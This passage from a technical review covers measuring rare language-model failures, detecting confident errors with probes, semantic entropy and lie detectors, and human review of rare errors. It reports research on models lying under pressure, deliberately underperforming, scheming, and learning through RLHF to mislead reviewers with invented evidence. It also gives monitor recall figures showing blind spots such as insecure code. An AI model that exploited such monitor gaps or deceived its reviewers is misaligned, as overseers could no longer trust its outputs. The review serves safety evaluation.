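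Angell and colleagues matched direct estimates of failure rates on 313 harmful requests and five models, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 runs per request, which would produce only one failure on average at that rate, so the comparison can't confirm accuracy for rarer failures. The researchers also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A precise rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about its paraphrases, and a tester has to measure many prompts before forecasting failures on untested ones.

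Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the partial answers into groups. They copy answers in sparse, promising groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total. For example, if one of eight equally weighted partial answers looks promising, the program could make four copies of it, each with a weight of 1/32, and keep four of the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32. The total weight of the failing answers estimates the failure rate, and this estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups.

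The method suits failures that develop gradually over a long answer, because the gain depends on early signs of failure. In the constant-time task, however, the first token separates the right solution from the wrong one. At a failure rate of 2 in 100,000, a set of 1,024 partial answers has only a 2% chance of containing a wrong start to copy.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic text in stories from a small model, where direct sampling put the rate at 1.24 in 100,000. Their best versions needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. One version's average over 40 trials was within 1% of the direct estimate, compared with 35% for steered proposals. This difference is not meaningful, because a single trial's standard deviation was larger than the rate and the direct estimate was based on only about 13 failures.

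Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic text and reused the old samples. Weighted ensemble estimates were then off by 1% to 14%, while estimates from steered proposals were 58% too low because the steered samples had concentrated on text that met the original definition.

| Method | Access | Labels | Main assumption |
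|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | Token probabilities of two checkpoints with the same tokenizer | One batch of 1,024 | The log rate stays straight as far as the target |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Token probabilities of the model and a less safe variant | 10 per setting to search, then 13 to 100 per setting to fit | The log rate is straight below 50% |
| Steered proposals | Internal values and examples of the behaviour | A pilot, then 500 to 1,000 per prompt | The steered model produces the target's kinds of failure |
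| Weighted ensemble sampling | Ability to continue partial answers; internal values for the better version | Every final answer, plus scores for partial ones | Partial answers show signs of the coming failure |

ALE suits a developer who has both checkpoints and wants to know how far fine-tuning reduced a known failure. Reporting the importance-sampling estimate beside it requires no extra labels, and a large gap between the two is a reason to collect more direct samples. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both can miss the same kind of failure.

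### Failures that nobody has specified

All four methods estimate the rate of a failure that the tester has already defined. The parser in the constant-time task looks for direct comparisons of the two secret strings. It would pass the hand-written loop, which leaks the same information, so the estimate would miss the loop even with amplification. Mistakes by the grader also carry over into the estimate.

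ALE's path is also better suited to failures that fine-tuning suppressed than to ones it introduced. If fine-tuning introduced a fault, moving past the starting model would make that fault rarer. ALE gives no estimate when the measured slope is zero or negative, so the tester would have to follow the path in the opposite direction, which requires someone to suspect the fault and write a check for it.

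A reviewer who reads the amplified answers may notice an unfamiliar fault and add it to the definition. But the reviewer will see only faults that the chosen prompts and path make common, and may not recognise a subtle one.

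## Detecting a confident error in a single output

An operator who has estimated the failure rate still needs a detector to identify which outputs are wrong. The detector scores each output and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of errors it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Confident errors have already passed the acceptance threshold, so the detector has to separate them from correct outputs that look equally certain.

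### Token probabilities and self-assessment

The signals that need the least extra computation use numbers the model already produces while answering. Huang and colleagues tested several of them on answers with a sequence confidence of at least 0.95, taking 500 errors and 500 correct answers from each model. On these answers, sequence confidence had an AUROC of 0.661 in the fine-tuned Mistral-7B and 0.723 in Qwen3-8B. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.686 and 0.732, perhaps because it also depends on how the small remaining probability is spread among other tokens.

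Neither signal can catch most confident errors without also flagging too many correct answers. A system that used final-layer entropy to flag 95% of the errors would also flag 85% of the correct confident answers from Mistral-7B and 76% of those from Qwen3-8B.

A model can also assess its own answer with a "Yes" or "No". Xie and colleagues compute a score by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of both replies, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75. This takes one extra pass through the model. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, the score's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86 for five open models.

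These figures cover all errors, so they can hide complete failure on the confident ones. AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. In Huang and colleagues' main table, 12.8% of the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's errors were above the confidence threshold. At that rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 on the less confident errors and 0.50, no better than chance, on the confident ones would still have an overall AUROC of 0.81.

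### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

Self-consistency uses agreement among repeated answers as a signal, so it requires only the ability to run the model. If answers can be full sentences, a program must first group those that mean the same thing, such as "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon".

Semantic entropy builds this grouping into a measure of uncertainty. A program sorts the sampled answers into clusters by meaning, often with a second language model that judges whether two answers imply each other. If cluster c has probability $P_c$, the semantic entropy is

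$$SE = -\sum_c P_c \log P_c$$

The simplest estimate of $P_c$ is the share of samples in the cluster. For the novelist born in Nantes, suppose six of ten samples name Lyon and the other four name four different towns. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −0.6 log 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 log 0.1, or 1.23. If all ten samples were worded differently and the program compared them as plain text, the entropy would be log 10, or 2.30, even if every sample named Lyon.

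Semantic entropy is zero if all ten samples give the same answer, whether that answer is Lyon or Nantes. The measure therefore catches errors when the model's answers vary across samples, but if the model gives the same answer every time, entropy can't show whether that answer is correct.

Fine-tuned models often repeat the same error when resampled. Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors at a temperature of 0.7, and 68.4% produced the same false name again, so even a rule that flagged any disagreement would catch at most about a third of these errors. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on fine-tuned ones.

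That comparison doesn't specify whether the two figures cover all answers or only the confident ones. If the base-model figure includes hesitant errors, part of the drop comes from the choice of errors and not from fine-tuning. A separate test on confident answers alone also suggests that agreement fails on confident errors, with an AUROC for self-consistency of 0.535 in Mistral-7B and 0.516 in Qwen3-8B. But the results for this test contradict each other, because the false-alarm rate of zero at 95% recall listed for Qwen3-8B would require an AUROC of at least 0.95. The high recurrence rate is better evidence of this failure than these AUROCs.

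At a higher sampling temperature, confident errors recur less often but are not much easier to detect. At a temperature of 1.0, only 44.1% of Mistral-7B's confident errors recurred, but the AUROC of self-consistency was still just 0.548. Correct answers probably vary more at that temperature too. The right answer appeared in 12.4% of the new samples, compared with 7.1% at a temperature of 0.7.

### Errors despite knowledge

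*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models make confident errors even on questions they can answer, so a stable error doesn't always mean that the model never learned the right answer. The researchers selected questions that a model got right in repeated attempts, then put each question in a different setting. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students take a hard test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

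The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated wrong answers from right ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classified as certain. Fine-tuning raised certainty. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the fine-tuned model's errors had one of at least 0.9.

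Many of these errors occurred on the same questions in both settings, so they were not random noise. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error in either setting did so in both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Another possible explanation for the Alice-and-Bob results is that the model may be imitating a mediocre student, because the prompt describes Alice as the smarter student and has Bob answer. The child setting has no such cue, yet it also produced confident errors. In both settings, the evidence that the model knows the right answer comes from the first test, which shows only that it can give that answer under one prompt.

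If a change of setting can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one, a change of wording might also expose the error. Kim and colleagues use this idea to separate errors that some rewording corrects from persistent errors, which no rewording corrects. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were correctable and 36% were persistent. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", only 4% of the errors were persistent and confident in every variant, and for 32% the models expressed doubt in at least one variant.

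An operator can't apply this test directly because it requires the right answer, and the operator sees only whether the answers change. Taking the majority answer over several rewordings usually wouldn't help, because for the median correctable error, Gemma gave the right answer in about 17% of rewordings and Llama in about 13%. If the rewordings were independent, ten of them would include at least one right answer 84% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama. Rewording is therefore more useful for revealing disagreement than for choosing an answer. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases give nearly the same labels as thirty.

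The same study ran seven existing detectors based on uncertainty. With answer-only instructions, the detectors missed an average of 34% of persistent errors and 36% of correctable ones. When the model could admit ignorance, they missed an average of 50% of the few persistent errors that remained. Results varied widely between detectors, and the comparison didn't hold their false-alarm rates equal. Even so, when fine-tuned models readily express doubt, the errors they still state flatly may be the ones that detectors miss most often.

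### Remedies at answering time

A system could also try to prevent confident errors while the model answers. Huang and colleagues tested five such remedies on fine-tuned models:

- A prompt tells the model to reply "I do not know" if it isn't completely confident.
- In self-correction, the model reviews its first answer and can confirm, change or withdraw it.
- In self-consistency, the model withholds its answer if fewer than 60% of five samples agree.
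- DoLa, a decoding method, subtracts part of an earlier layer's token scores from the final ones, to favour tokens that gain support late in the network.
- An entropy threshold withholds answers whose token probabilities are too spread out.

The test set contained equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of errors that the remedy removed, and the second is the share of correct answers that it kept.

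| Remedy | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% / 99.8% | 0.5% / 100% | 3.2% / 99.7% | 0.5% / 98.8% |
| "I do not know" prompt | 7.8% / 97.2% | 74.8% / 65.2% | 5.0% / 98.7% | 18.3% / 92.0% |
| Self-correction | 6.8% / 99.2% | 6.0% / 99.3% | 13.4% / 93.6% | 99.5% / 1.9% |
| Self-consistency | 6.3% / 99.0% | 1.5% / 100% | 5.2% / 99.5% | 4.6% / 98.6% |
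| DoLa | 6.2% / 99.5% | 5.7% / 80.5% | 3.4% / 99.0% | 2.2% / 98.3% |
| Entropy threshold | 8.3% / 97.7% | 7.7% / 98.3% | 7.4% / 98.7% | 4.8% / 99.0% |

No remedy removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. The real gains are smaller, since 3.7% of Mistral-7B's errors disappeared without any remedy, presumably because of small differences in prompting or grading.

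The ceiling of 8.3% depends on the 97% requirement. Without that requirement, the "I do not know" prompt removed three quarters of Qwen3-8B's confident errors, but also a third of its correct answers. In the main table, this model gives 5,140 confident right answers and 1,768 confident wrong ones. At the same rates, the prompt would remove about 1,320 of those errors and lose about 1,790 correct answers. This could be worthwhile if a person answers each question that gets an "I do not know" and an undetected error has serious consequences. It would make little sense for a model with one error in 10,000 answers, because thousands of correct answers would be lost for each error removed.

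The self-correction result for Tülu 3 shows how misleading recall alone can be. The model withdrew 99.5% of its errors but also nearly all its correct answers, so a withdrawal was almost no evidence that an answer was wrong.

### Linear probes

An operator with access to the model's weights can read its activations, the internal values that each layer produces. A linear probe turns the activations h of one layer into a score:

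$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The tester fits the probe's weights w and constant b on outputs labelled as right or wrong, without changing the language model. Running the probe adds almost no computation to producing the answer.

Huang and colleagues trained probes for three versions of Mistral-7B on 2,000 confident errors and 2,000 confident correct answers, then tested each probe on held-out answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.73–0.74 at layer 8 of 32 and 0.80–0.82 at layer 31. Final-layer entropy reached an AUROC of 0.69 on confident answers from a similar model, so the activations appear to contain information about errors that is missing from the output probabilities.

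A trained probe detects a weak warning of confident errors, even though the same paper concludes that these errors give no early warning inside the network. That conclusion applies to the logit lens, which shows only the tokens that each layer favours. In both confident errors and confident correct answers, no token has a clear lead until the last layers. A probe can use any direction in the activations that differs between right and wrong answers, including one that has no effect on which token leads.

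The probe may be detecting obscure subjects rather than false answers. Confident errors are most common on fairly obscure subjects, so recognising obscurity could be enough for an AUROC well above 0.5. The training and test answers came from the same mixture of trivia questions, and a test on a new topic would show how much of the signal carries over. It is also unclear where the examples came from. One of the three versions is labelled as the base model, which made only 97 confident errors in the main table, so most of the 2,000 must have come from another checkpoint.

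Kim and colleagues found that internal signals detected persistent errors better than disagreement among samples or verbal signs of doubt did. Of the three, only internal signals worked better on persistent errors than on correctable ones.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 can still miss most confident errors when the false-alarm rate must be low. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, it catches about 13% of confident errors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about a third at a rate of 5%. Real scores may have heavier or lighter tails, so the operator has to measure recall at the intended false-alarm rate.

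### Trained lie detectors

Another approach trains a language model to recognise when a statement is false and the speaker knows it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, built such detectors from the Gemma 3 models. To collect lies, they asked a model a question neutrally and then repeated it under pressure, for example by threatening the model with shutdown or casting it as a company's spokesperson. An answer that contradicted the neutral one counted as a candidate lie, and GPT-5 reviewed the candidates. The collection has about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and eight model families.

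They then fine-tuned each Gemma model to read a transcript and answer whether it had lied. They trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on both halves. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained kinds but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the unseen kinds, barely better than asking the original model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the bell-curve calculation used for the probes gives a recall of about 50% on the trained kinds and between 6% and 9% on the unseen kinds.

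More varied training data didn't close the gap. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each setting. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to read ASCII art transferred well to deliberate underperformance at chess, which also involves a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role play.

Larger models did much better without training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. Models of all sizes were better at judging a transcript presented as another AI's conversation than at answering "Did you lie?" about their own. This may be because a model can't observe what caused its own answer. If it chose an option because a star marked it in the prompt, its later explanation may leave out the star without an attempt to conceal it.

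The labels are uncertain too. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them, and some answers labeled as lies may come from the model playing a role or from random variation in its answers.

Lie detectors cover only some confident errors. A model that has wrongly learned that the novelist was born in Lyon gives that answer in every setting, so there is no contradiction or lie to detect. Lie detectors are more relevant when a model hides that it broke a rule. Errors despite knowledge fall between these cases, because the model can give the right answer elsewhere but the error may not be intended to mislead. No experiment has yet shown that a lie detector catches these errors.

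### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also ignore the model's confidence and measure how much a conversation differs from familiar ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark called MOOD. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure, so those failures would be new to the models. Testers often can't be sure of this with a commercial guard model, which may already have seen whatever failure they choose.

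They combined the guard model with two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The first uses perplexity, the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A language model trained on safe conversations gives unusual text low probabilities, so its perplexity is high. The second measures the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations h and those of safe training conversations:

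$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average of the safe activations and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. A deviation of 3 units counts as 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as 1 where the standard deviation is 3. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the unfamiliarity score. The researchers chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.

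The table shows recall for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
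| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, so most of its ability didn't carry over to new kinds of failure. The averages Feng and colleagues report are higher (38.8%, 44.8% and 45.7%) because they include this familiar kind. The additional detectors recovered part of the loss and used less compute than a bigger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger.

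The monitor fails almost completely on three of the seven kinds, which the averages don't show. Every version of it caught less than 2% of the insecure code, the kind closest to the constant-time task. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few telling tokens in a long exchange hardly change it.

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. The guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, while perplexity flagged only 10.9%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut its false alarms to 7.6% and left recall on failures unchanged. An operator can therefore remove such false alarms once someone has noticed and checked them.

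Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs suit failures that are rare across inputs, if the inputs that cause them look unusual. They can miss an error on a trivia question about a minor novelist, because it looks like any other trivia question. They are also poorly suited to failures that are rare across samples from the same prompt. If a prompt produces faulty code once in 50,000 runs, the input is the same every time, so only the output can reveal the failure.

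### Retrieval, tests and a second model

Outside evidence can expose an error no matter how certain the model is. A retrieval program searches for documents about the question and either gives them to the model or compares the answer with them. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered 54.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly without documents and 72.7% with them.

When a retrained model looked up documents only at low confidence, it achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the searches. But this rule leaves every confident error unchecked. To catch these errors, the system has to base some searches on other criteria, such as how harmful a mistake would be or how obscure the subject is.

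Giving the model documents doesn't guarantee a correction either. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, methods that drew on external knowledge corrected only about 20% of persistent errors, though other methods corrected almost none. The search may return the wrong page, or the model may give its own answer instead of the one in the text.

Automated tests can run generated code and check the result. These tests don't depend on the model's confidence, so they should catch confident and hesitant errors equally often if both involve the same faults. But each test covers only what its author thought to check. An ordinary functional test would pass the faulty comparison in the constant-time task, because the code gives the right result for every pair of strings. If the model writes its own tests, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

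Where no such test exists, a second model can answer the same question, and the system can flag any disagreement. This catches an error only if the second model doesn't make the same one. Suppose the first model makes 100 confident errors in a million answers. Comparing the answers exposes 98 of those errors if the second model gives the same wrong answer in 2 cases, but only 60 if it does so in 40. The system also raises a false alarm whenever the first model is right and the second is wrong, so a second model with an error rate of 2% would cause about 20,000 false alarms.

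Two models are more likely to share errors if they come from the same base model, if one was trained on the other's answers, or if both were pre-trained on text containing the same false claim. Repetition of a false claim in the training text could make a model both wrong and confident, so models may share confident errors most often. A tester can check this conjecture by giving the second model prompts that are known to produce confident errors in the first and counting how many of those errors it repeats.

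When a second model is used to check the first, their overall agreement rate doesn't show how often they make the same mistake. Two models that are each right 98% of the time agree on at least 96% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake. The second model should answer before it is shown the first one's answer, because a fluent, assertive answer may bias its own.

### Validating a detector

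A detector's recall over all errors can greatly overstate what it adds to a confidence threshold. Suppose a model makes 900 hesitant errors and 100 confident ones, and a detector catches 90% of the hesitant errors and 10% of the confident ones. Its overall recall is 82%. But the confidence threshold already withholds the 900 hesitant errors, so the detector catches only 10 of the 100 errors that the threshold misses.

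A detector's validation set should contain only outputs that the system would accept. The tester first runs the detector on correct accepted outputs from ordinary use and sets its threshold at the highest false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. The tester then measures recall on the confident errors at that threshold. AUROC averages recall over all false-alarm rates, most of them far too high for use, so it can't replace this measurement.

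Estimating recall and the false-alarm rate precisely takes enough cases of each kind. If a detector catches 20 of 50 confident errors, its recall is 40%, with an exact 95% interval of 26% to 55%. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many correct outputs. Ten false alarms in 10,000 correct outputs give a rate of 0.1%, with an interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. In MOOD, the 1% threshold flags about 22 of 2,160 safe conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%. The tester should also measure the false-alarm rate on new outputs, because it is usually slightly higher there than on the outputs used to choose the threshold.

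When there are too few real confident errors, the tester can take examples from a version of the model in which the failure has been amplified. The deployed model would assign low confidence to many of these examples, so the tester has to score them with that model and keep only those above its acceptance threshold. Errors taken from another model or written by hand are a weaker choice, because the detector may recognise their style rather than the error.

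Finally, the tester should leave whole kinds of failure out of the detector's training data, as Feng et al. and Hopkins et al. did, and report recall for each kind separately. The monitor that averaged 39.2% recall had a recall of 0.6% on insecure code, so the average would be of little use to an operator concerned mainly with insecure code. The result applies only to the model version tested, so the tester should validate the detector again whenever the model is updated.

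## Human review when errors are rare

Most detectors only flag an output, and a person then has to decide whether it is wrong. A confident error looks right, so a reviewer may examine it and still approve it. Because these errors are also rare, reviewers learn to expect correct outputs and become less willing to call anything wrong.

### Errors that persuade the reviewer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong outputs harder for people to reject. The models had 7 billion parameters and performed two tasks. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for it. In APPS, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

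For QuALITY, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For APPS, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers reviewed the QuALITY answers and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students reviewed the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. All reviewers practised on examples first and earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after the reinforcement learning. The table compares these two versions of the model, and its middle column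 covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved | Wrong judgements overall |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The rate at which reviewers approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS, while the models' accuracy barely improved. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more mistakes, depending on the task and reward, so the change wasn't due to a gullible minority either.

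After training, the models' errors were harder to catch with a quick check. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward the evidence was more plausible and their arguments were more consistent. Their wrong programs could also pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test.

The APPS reward closely resembled the way reviewers checked programs, so training directly favoured programs that would pass their checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often. The flaw therefore lies more in the reward than in reinforcement learning itself. On QuALITY, reviewers had three minutes, which is too short to read the whole passage, and they were already wrong more than 40% of the time before this training, when guessing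 would have made them wrong 50% of the time. The experiment is good early evidence that training can make errors more persuasive, but a rise of 24 points on small models from 2023 is weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording, because training changed both the content and the tone of the answers. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Reviewers thus seem to favor assertive answers, as the reward models do, though neither paper measures how many extra errors reviewers approve as a result.

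A newer experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), found the same overconfidence in people reviewing the work of a coding agent, a system that edits and runs code on its own. Thirty-six programmers each completed six tasks with one. The code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

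Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so an operator can't use these ratings to decide which approvals to recheck. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers succeeded more often than beginners (57% versus 17%), but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

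### Does an AI label make reviewers more lenient?

Reviewers may also trust an answer because of its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this score to a colleague or to an AI system. A list showed which of the five answers were right. The fair score was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points.

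When the initial score was too harsh, teachers' final scores were 1.386 points from the fair score if they thought a colleague had given the initial score, and 1.586 points if they thought an AI had. The difference was 0.200 points, or 14% of the colleague figure, and 0.302 points, or 22%, after statistical adjustment. When the initial score was too generous, the label had no significant effect.

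Labeling a score as AI-generated therefore doesn't make experts accept every kind of error. The label mattered less than the wrong score itself, since teachers' corrections still fell well short of the fair score when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. But all four groups saw an initial score, so the experiment can't show how much better teachers would have done without one.

Experts can also trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. An operator therefore can't assume that reviewers will defer to a model, or that telling them to be more sceptical will make them more accurate.

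### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to recognise errors from the amount of suspicion they need before they flag one. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct outputs and on d′ for errors. The reviewer flags every output above some cut-off. If H is the share of errors they flag and F is the share of correct outputs they flag, then

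$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer separates errors from correct outputs. The criterion, c, measures how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two distributions. If a share π of outputs are errors, the criterion with the lowest total cost is

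$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

Suppose a reviewer has d′ = 2.5, and missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct output. When half the outputs are errors, the best criterion is 0 and the reviewer misses 11% of the errors. When 1% are errors, the best criterion is 1.84 and the reviewer misses 72%. At 1 in 10,000, it is 3.68 and the reviewer misses 99%. The reviewer is equally able to tell errors from correct outputs in all three cases, but when errors are rare, approving almost everything minimizes mistakes.

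If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion when 1 in 10,000 outputs is wrong returns to almost exactly 0. The reviewer then catches 89% of errors but also flags 11% of correct outputs. Moving the criterion reduces misses only by adding false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, the reviewer needs more time or better evidence.

Much of the experimental evidence for this shift comes from studies without AI. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists.

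In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. One experiment compared hazard rates of 50% and 4%, and another, with different participants, compared 10% and 1%.

| Study | Share of targets | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | 50% | 12% |
| Evans and colleagues | About 1% | 30% |
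| Kosovicheva and colleagues | 50% | 18.2% |
| Kosovicheva and colleagues | 10% | 36.6% |
| Kosovicheva and colleagues | 4% | 39.7% |
| Kosovicheva and colleagues | 1% | 56.9% |

The driving results fit a change in criterion. When hazards fell from 50% to 4% of videos, the criterion c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while the change in d′, from 2.31 to 2.53, was not significant. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The mammography result is harder to interpret, because the radiologists read the rare cancers in a clinic and the common ones in a laboratory. But they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

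Both studies are only analogies for reviewing a language model's answers. Reading an answer for a minute differs greatly from glancing at a road, and neither study tested a rate as low as 1 in 10,000. The studies make it likely that reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but they can't be used to estimate that share.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer experiment, which used a simulated AI detector. People looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes, and a blue box marked the shape the detector had supposedly chosen. The detector was right in 50% to 95% of images, depending on the group. When it marked a wrong shape in an image with no T, people could notice the error just by looking inside the box. Nearly everyone did when the detector was right half the time, but people accepted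 significantly more of these false alarms when it was right 95% of the time.

That comparison is fragile because each person in the 95% group saw only two such false alarms. In a follow-up with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, the downward trend was not significant. The detector's misses caused more trouble than its false alarms. When it failed to mark a T, people were less likely to find the letter than a separate group who had searched without a detector. A system that highlights suspicious passages in a model's answer could likewise draw attention away from an error it missed.

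People's reliance on real generative AI can also depend on their recent experience with it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Fine-tuning that removes most failures should therefore make users rely more on the outputs that are still wrong, although the experiment didn't test error rates below 10%.

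### Warnings and planted errors

Warning reviewers takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Kosovicheva and colleagues told half the participants in their 1% and 10% experiment that people often miss rare events and should look for them carefully. The warning had no significant effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, those people estimated that the AI was wrong in more than a fifth of cases, so its errors were common, and people who said they noticed errors may not have corrected them.

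Planting errors in the reviewers' queue can measure how many failures a grader catches, and it also makes errors more common in the queue. Evans and colleagues inserted cases among those radiologists were reading, and they propose this method as a routine audit. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case, but the researchers had to invent patient records and keep the cases out of official reports. Planting text or code in a review queue should take much less work.

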